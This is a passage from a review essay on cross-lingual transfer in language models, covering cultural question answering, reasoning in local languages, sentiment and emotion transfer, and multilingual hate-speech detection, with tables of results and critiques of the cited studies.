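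Sakai and colleagues called a question easy if GPT-3.5 could answer it, and hard if GPT-3.5 failed but two human checkers agreed with the intended answer. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a small multilingual model from before the chatbot era, on one language at a time and tested it on all eight. On easy questions, accuracy for most language pairs was less than 10 percent lower than when the model was trained in the tested language. On hard questions, it was more than 20 percent lower. They conclude that questions requiring deeper knowledge need training data in the same language.

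That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because GPT-3.5 may fail a question that is badly written rather than cultural, and people also did worse on the hard set than on the easy one. Training on the other seven languages together gave 60.3 percent on the hard English questions, against 58.6 for training on English. The seven-language model saw far more examples, so this shows that enough data in other languages can make up for missing English data, even on hard questions, but not that other languages are as good as English per example. The result is now mostly of historical interest, since models like XLM-R had to learn nearly everything about a task from its training examples.

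### Newer reasoning models on cultural questions

More thinking does help stronger models with culture, contrary to the 2025 finding. *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with thinking off and on. The mathematical tests were MGSM and a translated set of competition problems. The cultural tests were FORK and CulturalBench, which has 1,696 English questions about 45 countries and regions. The table gives the change in accuracy when thinking is on.

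| Model | Competition mathematics | School mathematics (MGSM) | CulturalBench | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.9 | +6.4 | +2.1 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +9.9 | +4.9 | +2.7 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +12.1 | +3.5 | +2.5 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +32.7 | −2.9 | +4.6 | +6.0 |

Thinking helped all of these models on CulturalBench and the two largest on FORK. Those two improved at least as much on FORK as on school mathematics, though they improved far more on competition mathematics than on anything else. The FORK scores fit a test of 184 questions, so the small losses in the first two rows amount to only one or two questions. The earlier study lengthened the reasoning of models that were already thinking, so its results may differ because some thought about a custom can help a model even when a lot more does not.

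These results depend heavily on what a model learned before its reasoning training. Ye and colleagues included two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. With thinking on, the Qwen-based model scored 20 points higher than the Llama-based one on MGSM but 19 points lower on FORK. Reasoning training evidently did not remove the difference in what the two base models knew about food.

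A model may recall a country's customs better when it reasons in that country's language. Ye and colleagues trained models to choose, for each question, whether to reason in English or in the language associated with the culture. Their 4-billion-parameter model gained 4.4 points on FORK and 1.9 on CulturalBench. As judged by GPT-5-mini, the trained models recalled fewer cultural facts per question, but a larger share were correct (in the 32-billion-parameter model, 57 percent against 46). Ye and colleagues argue that the local language's advantage does not shrink as models grow, unlike in school mathematics. They base this on the questions where the model switched languages. The overall gain did shrink, to 0.7 points on both cultural tests for the largest model, so the practical benefit may be small for strong models.

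Reasoning in the local language isn't enough by itself. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in Japanese using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The problems were mostly in mathematics, code and logic. The trained model always reasoned in Japanese, but it did worse on all three cultural and moral tests. Its score fell from 88.3 to 86.7 percent on a test of everyday Japanese moral judgements, and from 97.9 to 85.8 on a test of cultural bias. It also lost 3.7 points on moral judgements that came from English speakers and that Jinnai had translated into Japanese. Because the loss was not confined to Japanese culture, Jinnai suspects that the model's social judgement weakened in general because the training left it out.

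An earlier stage of the same model's training had a much larger effect. Its developers continued pretraining Qwen3-8B on a large amount of Japanese text, then tuned it further. The original Qwen3-8B scores 70.8 percent on the Japanese moral test, 17.5 points below the Japanese version. On the translated English judgements, the difference is only 3.0 points. The two models also differ in their later tuning, but the large gap on the Japanese test seems to reflect cultural knowledge that came from pretraining on Japanese text and that reasoning training did not provide.

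*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) had models write out common-sense knowledge about different cultures, and found that they expressed it best in English, even for Arabic, Chinese and Japanese culture. But adding such statements to the prompt for Arabic and Indonesian questions helped most when the statements were in the native language.

At least one culture-specific skill transfers well. *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model to translate names that differ between cultures. The film *Home Alone*, for example, is known in Italy as *Mamma, ho perso l'aereo* ("Mum, I missed the plane"). Training on five Asian and Semitic languages raised name accuracy in five European and Turkic languages by 7.3 points, and training in the opposite direction produced a gain of 6.3 points. Since the model never saw the correct names in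 the tested languages during this training, it must have learned to make better use of names it already knew. The task is culture-specific but not subjective, because each name has an accepted translation that a program can check.

### Weak transfer on tasks with one right answer

None of these results shows what share of the gain was recovered. Sakai and colleagues trained matching models in each language, but compared their final scores rather than their gains. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) measured the gains, but only on tasks with a single right answer. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and training favours the attempts that did better than the rest. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, separately in each of 11 languages, on 62 kinds of puzzle in areas such as arithmetic,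 logic and geometry. A program generated the puzzles in every language and checked the answers. All runs had the same number of steps, and the reward included a bonus for reasoning in English.

The table shows the average gains on new puzzles of the kinds used in training.

| Language tested | Gain from training in it (points) | Gain from English | Share recovered | Gain from the best other language | Share recovered |
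|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 0.85 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 0.96 |
| German | 26.4 | 22.9 | 0.87 | 24.7 (Spanish) | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 20.5 | 0.75 | 22.6 (Russian) | 0.82 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 0.74 | 25.6 (Telugu) | 0.83 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 0.61 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 0.74 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 0.54 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 0.64 |

Spanish training recovers 24.6 of the 25.6 points that French training adds in French, so French examples are barely needed. In Swahili, even the best substitute recovers only 20.5 of 32.2 points, and English recovers little more than half. These logic puzzles are neither subjective nor cultural. If English training on jokes or sentiment recovers 60 percent of the possible gain in Swahili, it does no worse than on the puzzles, and subjectivity is not needed to explain the shortfall. Later comparisons should therefore hold the language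 constant, or at least compare languages in which the model is about equally proficient.

Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the one-point difference between Spanish and French training could be chance. The 11.7-point difference in Swahili, averaged over nine models, is much too large to be chance, but it depends on practice with the same kinds of puzzle. On 30 kinds that the models had not trained on, Swahili training added 7.4 points in Swahili and English training added 5.9, or 80% as much. In French, English training did as well as French training. Part of the advantage of Swahili data may therefore come from familiarity with the Swahili wording of the practised puzzles.

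Training in another language can also damage an objective skill, as English retrieval examples did in Tamil. After further training in one language, Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to reason, lost an average of 16 points on difficult mathematics in that language and 21 in the others. Training on English puzzles mostly prevented such losses.

### Which tasks gain from more languages

Another way to look for an effect of task type is to start with English training examples and add other languages. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) did this for summarising news, following general instructions and solving mathematics problems. For each task, they started with 10,000 English examples and added up to 5,000 each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They also tested Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which they never added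 to the training data.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, training on additional languages narrowed the gap between English and other languages by 6.8 percent for instructions, 8.7 percent for summaries and 22.7 percent for mathematics. Scores for instructions and summaries stopped improving after about 400 examples per language, while mathematics scores needed roughly thirteen times as many to peak. The gap in mathematics was also larger at the start, which left more room for improvement. In a 35-billion-parameter model, training on English examples alone worked nearly as well as training on any mixture of languages.

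Shimabucoro and colleagues conclude that the type of task changes how much a model benefits from more multilingual data, but not how cross-lingual transfer behaves. In all three tasks, scores in the languages left out of training tended to rise and fall with scores in the languages included, and remained lower by about the same amount. This counts against the idea that transfer works differently for tasks closer to taste and style. Instruction following is the closest of the three to a subjective task, because GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and creativity.

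Two of their results make the conclusion less certain. The rank correlation between included and excluded languages was strong for mathematics in the 7-billion-parameter model (0.77) and for instructions (0.67), but weak for summaries (0.24, which could be chance). In a further experiment, the choice of languages mattered only for some tasks. Adding just Spanish and French did little for instructions and summaries in languages with other scripts, but for mathematics it worked as well as adding Japanese and Chinese.

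The instruction ratings behind that second result are noisy. After training with Spanish and French, the model's answers in Arabic averaged 3.24, against 3.62 after training with Japanese and Chinese. In Korean the averages were 3.66 and 3.75. But Korean ratings after training in English alone varied from 3.44 to 3.69 across three series of runs, so only the Arabic difference is larger than this variation. The raters also gave the lowest mark to any answer in the wrong language, so some of the improvement may come from models learning to reply in the user's language.

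That requirement may also be why other researchers describe the opposite pattern. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) write that open-ended language tasks, such as summarising and dialogue, tend to benefit more from multilingual training than structured ones, such as classification and reasoning. They cite the Shimabucoro study and a 2024 paper by Kew and colleagues. But the 7-billion-parameter results from Shimabucoro and colleagues show the reverse, with mathematics gaining most. The claim better fits their experiment with scripts, in which the language tasks depended more on which languages were in the mixture, perhaps because a summary has to be in good Korean and a numerical answer does not.

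In their own experiments, Dhaliwal and colleagues did 220 training runs on translated data. The runs covered two structured tasks, school mathematics and API calling (writing the exact command that a piece of software needs). Compared with training on English alone, adding the test language raised accuracy by a median of 8.4 points in mathematics and 9.3 in API calling. Adding a different language instead raised it by 1.6 and 3.4 points. As a share of the gain from the test language, the gain from another language was about twice as large in API calling as in mathematics. Transfer can therefore differ a good deal even between two tasks with fixed answers, so a difference of that size between mathematics and humour would not by itself be evidence that subjectivity is responsible.

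## Sentiment and emotion: which language is best to train on

If the tone of a text depends on shared culture, the best source language for a sentiment task should be one whose speakers are culturally similar to the target language's, even if the grammars differ. Sun, Ahn and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on 16 languages in *Cross-Cultural Similarity Features for Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning of Pragmatically Motivated Tasks*. Measures of cultural similarity helped them choose a source language for sentiment, but not for parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences). However, the review datasets they trained on differed in size and subject as well as language. Later experiments suggest that these differences, and how well a model knows the target language, matter at least as much as culture.

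### Three stand-ins for culture

Sun and colleagues estimated cultural similarity from text, using three measures that compare a source language s with a target language t.

One measure is how much a language leaves to context. An English speaker asks "Did you eat lunch?", while a Korean speaker can leave out the "you". Sun and colleagues counted what share of the words in a large news collection were pronouns (ptr) and what share were verbs (vtr), then divided the target's share by the source's:

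LCR-pron(s, t) = ptr(t) / ptr(s)

LCR-verb(s, t) = vtr(t) / vtr(s)

A value near 1 means the two languages leave about the same amount unsaid. If pronouns made up 8 percent of the words in the source and 2 percent in the target, LCR-pron would be 0.25. German and English had the highest pronoun shares, and Korean and Japanese had low ones, which fits the usual description of the first two as low-context and the last two as high-context. But the measure also picks up differences in grammar. Turkish had an unusually high share of verbs, which Sun and colleagues attribute to how much information its verb endings carry.

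Another measure is how well set phrases survive word-for-word translation. "Like father, like son" becomes *tel père, tel fils* in French, but the Japanese equivalent means "a frog's child is a frog". For each target language, Sun and colleagues collected 500 phrases of two or three words that occur together far more often than chance would explain. They looked these phrases up in translated TED talks. A word counted as a hit if one of its dictionary translations appeared in the matching sentence, and as a miss otherwise:

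LTQ(s, t) = average over phrases of [hits / (hits + misses)]

They then rescaled the averages across source languages. Few of the phrases were idioms. In four European languages, 19 percent of the two-word phrases and 4 percent of the three-word ones appeared in Wiktionary's lists of idioms. But scores based on those lists were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92.

The last measure is how far apart emotion words lie. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Sun and colleagues aligned the embeddings of two languages using a bilingual dictionary from which they had removed the emotion words. They then checked where the words for 24 emotion concepts had landed. If "proud" and German *stolz* mean the same thing, they should end up close together even though nobody told the program that they match. The formula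 is:

ESD(s, t) = (1/24) Σ cos(v(s, e), v(t, e))

Here v(s, e) is the embedding of emotion e in the source language, and the sum runs over all 24 emotions. ESD stands for "emotion semantics distance", but the printed formula measures similarity, because the cosine is higher for words that are closer together. A distance would use 1 minus the cosine. The mismatch makes little difference to the experiment, because the model that used the scores could learn from them in either direction.

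The emotion measure seems to capture something cultural. In Chinese, the nearest neighbours of the word for "hope" were "want" and "pity", while in Arabic they were "love" and "joy". When Sun and colleagues linked each language to the two closest to it on this measure, 76 percent of the links fell within one cultural area, such as East Asia or Western Europe, compared with 59 percent when they used grammatical distance.

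### Choosing a source for sentiment and for parsing

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT, an early multilingual model, on positive and negative reviews in each language and tested it on all the others. This gave a measured ranking of 15 possible source languages for each target language. They then trained a second model to predict the ranking from facts about each pair of languages, and tested it on a target language left out of its training. They did the same for parsing, using a different model to measure the rankings.

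The starting point was LangRank, an existing method that uses 13 facts to rank source languages, including dataset size, vocabulary overlap, and the distance between the languages in grammar, sound and geography. Its predictions were scored by mean average precision. Suppose the three best sources for a language appear first, second and fifth in the predicted ranking. The precision at those places is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which averages 0.87. Mean average precision is this figure averaged over all target languages, here multiplied by 100.

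| Information used to rank the sources | Sentiment | Parsing |
|---|---|---|
| LangRank alone | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| LangRank and all three cultural measures | 76.0 | 61.7 |
| The same, without the context measure | 75.0 | 60.3 |
| The same, without the set-phrase measure | 72.4 | 63.1 |
| The same, without the emotion measure | 77.7 | 58.2 |

The first two rows show the paper's main result. The cultural measures improved the choice of source language for sentiment by 4.7 points and made it slightly worse for parsing. With only 16 target languages, that gain could come from a large improvement in one or two of them.

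The last row fits the theory poorly. Sentiment analysis is about feelings, so the emotion measure should have helped it most, but the ranking was better without it. For parsing, where emotion should be irrelevant, removing the measure made the ranking 3.5 points worse. Sun and colleagues call this surprising. They also tried another starting point, a list of 512 numbers that a translation system had learned for each language. With that starting point, the emotion measure improved the ranking by 1.2 points for sentiment and 4.4 for parsing. The three measures together also improved parsing, from 43.0 to 49.7, although the starting point was so poor at parsing that almost any extra information might have helped.

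Dataset size is a bigger problem for the cultural explanation. Using only the sizes of the two datasets, the ranking model scored 68.0 for sentiment, not far below the 73.0 it got from the cultural measures and a measure of vocabulary richness. Grammatical and similar distances gave only 44.9. The sentiment datasets ranged from 417 reviews in Tamil to 56,333 in German, so a language with a lot of data was a good first guess at the best source. For parsing, the grammatical group scored highest at 58.0, followed by the cultural group at 46.5 and dataset size at 37.2. Different measures clearly work best for the two tasks, but that need not be because one of the tasks is cultural.

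### Arabic, Korean or Japanese for Turkish

Sun and colleagues tried to remove the effect of dataset size in one example. Turkish resembles Korean and Japanese in grammar, but its speakers share a long history with Arabic speakers. The team cut every sentiment dataset to the size of the Turkish one, 907 reviews, with the same balance of positive and negative. Arabic was the best of the three source languages for Turkish, followed by Korean and then Japanese. The ranking model with the cultural measures correctly put Arabic first, while LangRank alone put Japanese above Arabic.

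This result doesn't establish that culture matters more than grammar, because the reviews were about different things. The Turkish reviews were of restaurants, the Arabic ones of hotels, the Korean ones of films and the Japanese ones of products on Amazon. Complaints about slow service and dirty tables have more in common with hotel reviews than with reviews of films or products. The Turkish and Arabic reviews also came from the same 2016 collection, while the others did not. Arabic, the best source, was therefore the closest to Turkish in subject as well as in culture, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A fair test would use restaurant reviews in all four languages.

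Even a perfect ranking of source languages would not show how much the choice matters, because the best might beat the worst by one point or by twenty. The study also used only short reviews with two labels, and its model was far weaker than current ones.

### Why Serbian news worked and Croatian news did not

A later study of news shows how much the choice of texts can matter. Andrenšek, Koloski and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and explaining training strategies for zero-shot cross-lingual news sentiment analysis*, fine-tuned XLM-R on 10,427 Slovenian articles that readers had labelled by whether the news made them feel positive, neutral or negative, then tested it in six other languages without further training.

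Croatian and Serbian are closely related to Slovenian and so similar to each other that their speakers can usually converse easily. Yet a version of the model that was first trained on single paragraphs scored an F1 of 76.7 in Serbian and only 56.6 in Croatian. It did better in Albanian (70.8) than in Croatian, and even in Estonian (61.6), which is not an Indo-European language. The Serbian score was also higher than the 70.8 it got in Slovenian, its training language.

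Andrenšek and colleagues then measured how far each dataset was from the Slovenian one, using both texts and labels. Serbian was the closest and Croatian the farthest, and scores generally fell with distance. They suggest that differences in topic explain part of this, since the Slovenian articles are mostly about business and finance. Their test for topic differences gave by far the highest value for Croatian, but that value also rises with the number of articles, and the Croatian set has ten times as many as most of the others.

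Who chose and labelled the articles may also affect the scores. A Slovenian media-monitoring company chose and labelled the Serbian, Bosnian, Macedonian and Albanian articles, with a single annotator. The two sets with the lowest scores, Croatian and Estonian, came from media houses in those countries. Because the company works with Slovenian news, it may have chosen or labelled articles in a way that suits a model trained on Slovenian.

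The Croatian articles do not seem especially difficult in themselves. Mistral 7B, a general language model given nine labelled Slovenian articles in its prompt, scored 66.8 in Croatian and 65.5 in Slovenian. It also beat the fine-tuned models in four of the six languages. XLM-R was fine-tuned on thousands of examples and may have learned patterns specific to the Slovenian dataset that Mistral could not pick up from nine. But most of the test sets have 200 articles or fewer, so small differences in score mean little.

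### Predicting the best source since 2020

Researchers have continued to look for a rule for choosing source languages, and their findings often conflict, as *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) notes. That study found that the most useful measure of similarity depends on the task, which supports the more general half of Sun and colleagues' conclusion. (Linguistic similarity comes up again in the section on hate speech.)

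How well sentiment training transfers between languages remains hard to predict. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) trained three models on pairs drawn from 12 African languages, in 816 runs. They checked whether a model transfers better between two languages when it represents translations of the same sentence similarly. For recognising names and tagging parts of speech, the best measure of similarity had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 with the transfer scores. For sentiment, the correlations were weaker and mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

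For sentiment, each target language had five possible source languages. The similarity measure placed the best source in its top three for 17 to 50 percent of targets, depending on the model, while picking three at random would include it 60 percent of the time. Idris and colleagues treat this result as inconclusive, which seems right, because the sentiment data covered only six languages and consisted of tweets, while the similarity measure used formal sentences. The result is therefore weak evidence that sentiment depends on something other than language.

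### How much of the gain crosses over

These studies compare source languages but don't test whether sentiment transfers worse than other tasks. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared three tasks in English and Korean with XLM-R in *Analyzing Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Supervised NLP Tasks*. They conclude that transfer was strongest for judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, weaker for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and weakest for reading comprehension. If so, sentiment transferred better than reading comprehension even though it is more subjective.

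They based this order on the percentage fall in scores when the training data were in the other language. But guessing gets about half the answers right on a two-way sentiment test and almost none in reading comprehension, so the table instead estimates how much of the gain from training remains when the data are in the other language. It assumes that an untrained model would score 50 percent on sentiment and zero on the other tasks.

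| Task | Trained in English, tested in Korean | Trained in Korean, tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Reading comprehension (F1, partial credit) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Reading comprehension (exact answers only) | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Sentiment transfers better or worse than reading comprehension depending on how one scores the reading answers. Sentence similarity has an advantage over both because its Korean data are translations of the English data. The sentiment comparison is also not quite fair, since the Korean set has 200,000 reviews and the English set has 50,000. English training might recover more than 0.73 of the Korean gain if the two sets were the same size.

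### Emotion in 28 languages

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that allows a much larger comparison. Teams had to decide which of six emotions (joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust) most people would think the writer of a short text felt. A text could have several emotions or none. In one track, teams could train on examples in the target language, and in another they could use only examples in other languages. The table compares the best F1 scores, multiplied by 100, in the 28 languages included in both tracks.

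| Language | With target-language examples | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 65.7 | 50.8 | −14.9 |
| Emakhuwa | 32.5 | 21.0 | −11.5 |
| Amharic | 77.3 | 66.1 | −11.2 |
| Yoruba | 46.1 | 36.0 | −10.1 |
| Somali | 57.7 | 48.8 | −8.9 |
| Tigrinya | 59.1 | 50.5 | −8.6 |
| Sundanese | 55.0 | 46.7 | −8.3 |
| Algerian Arabic | 66.9 | 58.8 | −8.1 |
| Oromo | 61.6 | 54.2 | −7.4 |
| Tatar | 84.6 | 78.9 | −5.7 |
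| Brazilian Portuguese | 68.3 | 62.9 | −5.4 |
| Hausa | 75.1 | 70.9 | −4.2 |
| Romanian | 79.4 | 76.7 | −2.7 |
| English | 82.3 | 79.7 | −2.6 |
| Ukrainian | 72.6 | 70.2 | −2.4 |
| Chinese | 70.9 | 68.9 | −2.0 |
| Latin American Spanish | 84.9 | 83.1 | −1.8 |
| German | 74.0 | 72.7 | −1.3 |
| Hindi | 92.6 | 91.9 | −0.7 |
| Swahili | 38.6 | 38.1 | −0.5 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 62.9 | 63.2 | +0.3 |
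| Igbo | 60.0 | 60.5 | +0.5 |
| Russian | 90.1 | 90.6 | +0.5 |
| Afrikaans | 69.9 | 70.5 | +0.6 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 54.8 | 55.5 | +0.7 |
| Swedish | 62.6 | 64.5 | +1.9 |
| Marathi | 88.4 | 90.3 | +1.9 |

Without target-language examples, scores fell by only 4.0 points on average, a small loss for a task as subjective as judging the emotions in a stranger's post. Eight languages showed no loss. The largest losses were mostly in languages with little text on the web, such as Kinyarwanda and Emakhuwa. Nearly all the well-resourced languages lost less than 3 points, with Brazilian Portuguese an exception.

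The two tracks had different winners, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. The team Pai, which combined five large language models, came first in 20 of the 28 languages in the first track. In the second, Deepwave came first in 24 languages by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 separately for each target language on examples in all the others. Each of its models was therefore trained on far more emotion examples than any single language could supply. One team, Maomao, finished in the top two for Afrikaans in both tracks, scoring 68.7 with Afrikaans examples allowed and 70.5 without.

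Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa allow a cleaner comparison because the Emakhuwa texts, mostly news headlines, are translations of the Portuguese ones. Without examples in the target language, the best score was 55.5 in Portuguese and 21.0 in Emakhuwa. The texts describe the same events and suggest the same feelings in both languages, so most of the 34.5-point gap must come from how badly the models understand Emakhuwa.

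### The same model with and without target-language data

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset behind most of the competition. It also reports results for five smaller models, each trained both on the target language and on related languages, so differences between teams do not affect the comparison. One of the five, LaBSE, scored an average of 10.5 points lower when trained on related languages. This average covers 23 languages and leaves out Romanian, whose published scores are identical in both settings, probably by mistake.

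The losses follow a different pattern from those in the competition. English lost 27.5 points, nearly as much as Igbo (27.8), though the model was certainly better at English. The English texts were personal stories from Reddit, and almost half of the English test items were labelled with more than one emotion, compared with 19 percent in Swedish and 10 percent in Afrikaans. A model trained on languages related to English may have learned to give too few labels.

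Nigerian Pidgin is a similar case. LaBSE lost 18 points on it when trained on Swahili and Yoruba. About half of the Swahili texts express no emotion, compared with only 4 percent of the Pidgin texts. In the competition, Deepwave could train on every other language and lost nothing on Pidgin. A large loss in one experiment can therefore come from an unlucky choice of source data, and is weak evidence of how well the task can transfer.

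LaBSE scored 3 points higher on Tatar when trained on Russian and Ukrainian than when trained on Tatar. Tatar is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, so this could be another case of cultural contact mattering more than grammar. But the Russian and Ukrainian data also had five times as many examples, and two of the other four models did better with Tatar data.

Some of the scores from training on the target language look too low to be a fair standard. XLM-R scored 33.7 on the Hindi test after training on Hindi, but 70.0 after training on related languages. Training made only two passes through the data, which was probably not enough for the smaller sets. LaBSE's scores are steadier, but its drop from training on other languages instead of the target language might be larger with longer training.

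### When the same scene calls for a different emotion

These datasets label different texts in each language, so they can't show whether two cultures would feel differently about the same text. Few tests measure this. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) notes that standard multilingual benchmarks focus on meaning and rarely measure whether sentiment is preserved between languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 51 benchmarks, found that 56 percent of their datasets, counted once per language, were translations. Low-resource languages were tested on one to three kinds of task, compared with 14 for high-resource languages.

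In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a test around cultural differences in emotion. White lanterns, for instance, suggest mourning to many people in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive to others. The test has 1,166 written scenes in seven languages, plus 400 with pictures. The scenes are translations of each other, but the correct answers can differ between languages because at least five native speakers of each language chose them from a list of 14 emotions.

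Models from 2024 and 2025 did poorly on the written scenes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched the majority 61.8 percent of the time in English, 33.6 in Spanish and 29.6 in Japanese. GPT-4o was more even, with 53.7 percent in English, 50.4 in Swahili and 43.0 in Japanese. Nobody trained the models for this task, so the scores don't measure gains from cross-lingual training. They do show the risk that a model trained on the English labels would learn many wrong answers for Japanese.

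We don't know how often this would happen with ordinary text, because Dai and colleagues kept only scenes for which three language models had predicted different emotions in different languages, and then favoured those with the largest differences. With 14 emotions to choose from, two panels from the same country might also often disagree, as with the toxicity labels earlier.

Some of the errors also come from the language of the instructions. On the Japanese scenes with pictures, Gemma 3 27B scored 30.5 percent with Japanese instructions, 39.3 percent with Arabic and 44.1 percent with English. The score with Japanese instructions evidently understates how well the model can identify what Japanese people would feel.

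## Hate speech in fourteen languages: explicit insults and implied ones

Readers often disagree about whether a post is hateful, and some posts are hateful only to people who know the history behind them. For *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a hate-speech detector in each of 14 languages and tested every detector on all 14. A few worked as well in a related language as a detector trained in that language, but most did worse than a model with no hate-speech training. Pooling all the languages sharply lowered scores in Persian, Malay and Bengali. Open abuse was easier to recognise across languages than sarcasm or allusion, though other studies show that detectors also miss implied hate in the language they were trained on.

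### Fourteen detectors, 196 tests

For each language, Bokaei and colleagues took public datasets, mostly of tweets, and reduced the labels to hate and not hate. They used about 9,000 training examples per language where they could, half of them hateful, so that English would not score higher just because it had more data. Several languages had fewer, and Persian had only 2,060. The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Scores are macro-F1, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs.

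In the paper, detectors trained and tested in the same language scored from 75 in Korean and Chinese to 96 in English. Most scores were much lower when the training and test languages differed. The detector trained on English scored 78 in French and 69 in German, while those trained on French and German scored 94 and 90 in their own languages. The detector trained on Chinese scored 38 in Arabic. Half of the Arabic test posts are hateful, so guessing at random would score about 50, and giving every post the same label would score 33.

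Among the best transfers were Urdu to Hindi (85), Arabic to Persian (80), Urdu to Bengali (79) and Indonesian to Malay (78). The paper lists the same scores as the in-language results for Hindi, Persian, Bengali and Malay, meaning the results of training and testing on the same language. But according to its text, Arabic and Indonesian training beat Persian training on Persian, and a later table gives 80 for Hindi and 70 for Bengali. The listed scores may instead be the best from any single training language, in which case the true in-language scores for these four languages are lower.

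### Compared with no training at all

The paper also repeats the experiments with two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, whose in-language scores are consistent throughout. The table uses the Gemma 4 results to estimate the share of the gain recovered. These shares are approximate because the untrained scores come from an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4, which may not be the version the team fine-tuned.

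| Language tested | Untrained | Trained on English | Trained on the best other language | Trained on the language tested | Share recovered, English | Share recovered, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 60 | 60 | 80 (Urdu) | 78 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Hindi | 64 | 64 | 84 (Urdu) | 84 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Malay | 58 | 51 | 79 (Indonesian) | 79 | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| Indonesian | 55 | 55 | 81 (Arabic) | 84 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
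| Korean | 55 | 57 | 75 (Chinese) | 81 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Persian | 64 | 60 | 75 (Arabic, Indonesian) | 82 | −0.22 | 0.61 |
| Spanish | 76 | 83 | 83 (English, French) | 92 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| French | 78 | 81 | 81 (English) | 95 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| German | 78 | 73 | 73 (English, French) | 96 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

English training never recovered half of the gain, and in 136 of the 182 pairs of different languages the trained model scored below the untrained one. On the earlier logic puzzles, English training recovered more than half of the gain even in Swahili. At first sight, this contrast is the clearest evidence so far that a subjective task transfers worse.

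But each language's hate speech dataset has its own posts, annotators and definition of hate, whereas the puzzles were the same in every language and a program marked them all by the same rules. A German hate speech test therefore checks agreement with the German dataset's rules as well as understanding of German. Fine-tuning on English may teach a model the English dataset's rules, which give worse results in German than the model's original, vaguer idea of hate.

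Scores can fall much less when the dataset changes but the language stays the same. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 10,000 Persian tweets and used them to test a detector trained on an older Persian dataset. It scored 74.8, compared with 79.0 for a model trained on the new tweets and 49.9 for an untrained one. Training on the older dataset therefore gave about 0.86 of the improvement that training on the new tweets gave. This may overstate how well the older dataset works, because the researchers used a similar detector to help select half of the new tweets.

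### Pooling helps some languages and harms others

Bokaei and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on three mixtures. The first pooled all the training data, about 97,000 examples. The second took 2,000 examples from each language. For the third, they grouped languages that transferred well to one another and trained one model on each group. The groups were Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian; Urdu, Hindi and Bengali; Indonesian and Malay; Korean and Chinese; and English, French, Spanish and German. Turkish did not fit into any group.

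| Language tested | One language | All data pooled | Equal shares | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 90 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Urdu | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Arabic | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Indonesian | 82 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
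| French | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| German | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Korean | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Chinese | 75 | 72 | 76 | 78 |
| Average | 85.0 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The averages in the last row come from the scores above, because several averages in the paper's text do not match its tables. The text gives an average gain of 5.62 points from cluster training, but the scores give 2.9. It also gives an average loss of 5.43 points for the languages that pooling harmed, but the scores for those seven languages give 9.7. The text reports that equal shares produced small gains for most low-resource languages, but Persian, Bengali and Malay still lost between 10 and 15 points.

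Some of these losses are uncertain because their starting scores are doubtful. If Bengali really starts at 70, pooling lowered its score by 4 points instead of 13. But the harm is well supported, since pooling lowered scores in Persian, Hindi, Bengali and Malay by 9 to 14 points in both Gemma models.

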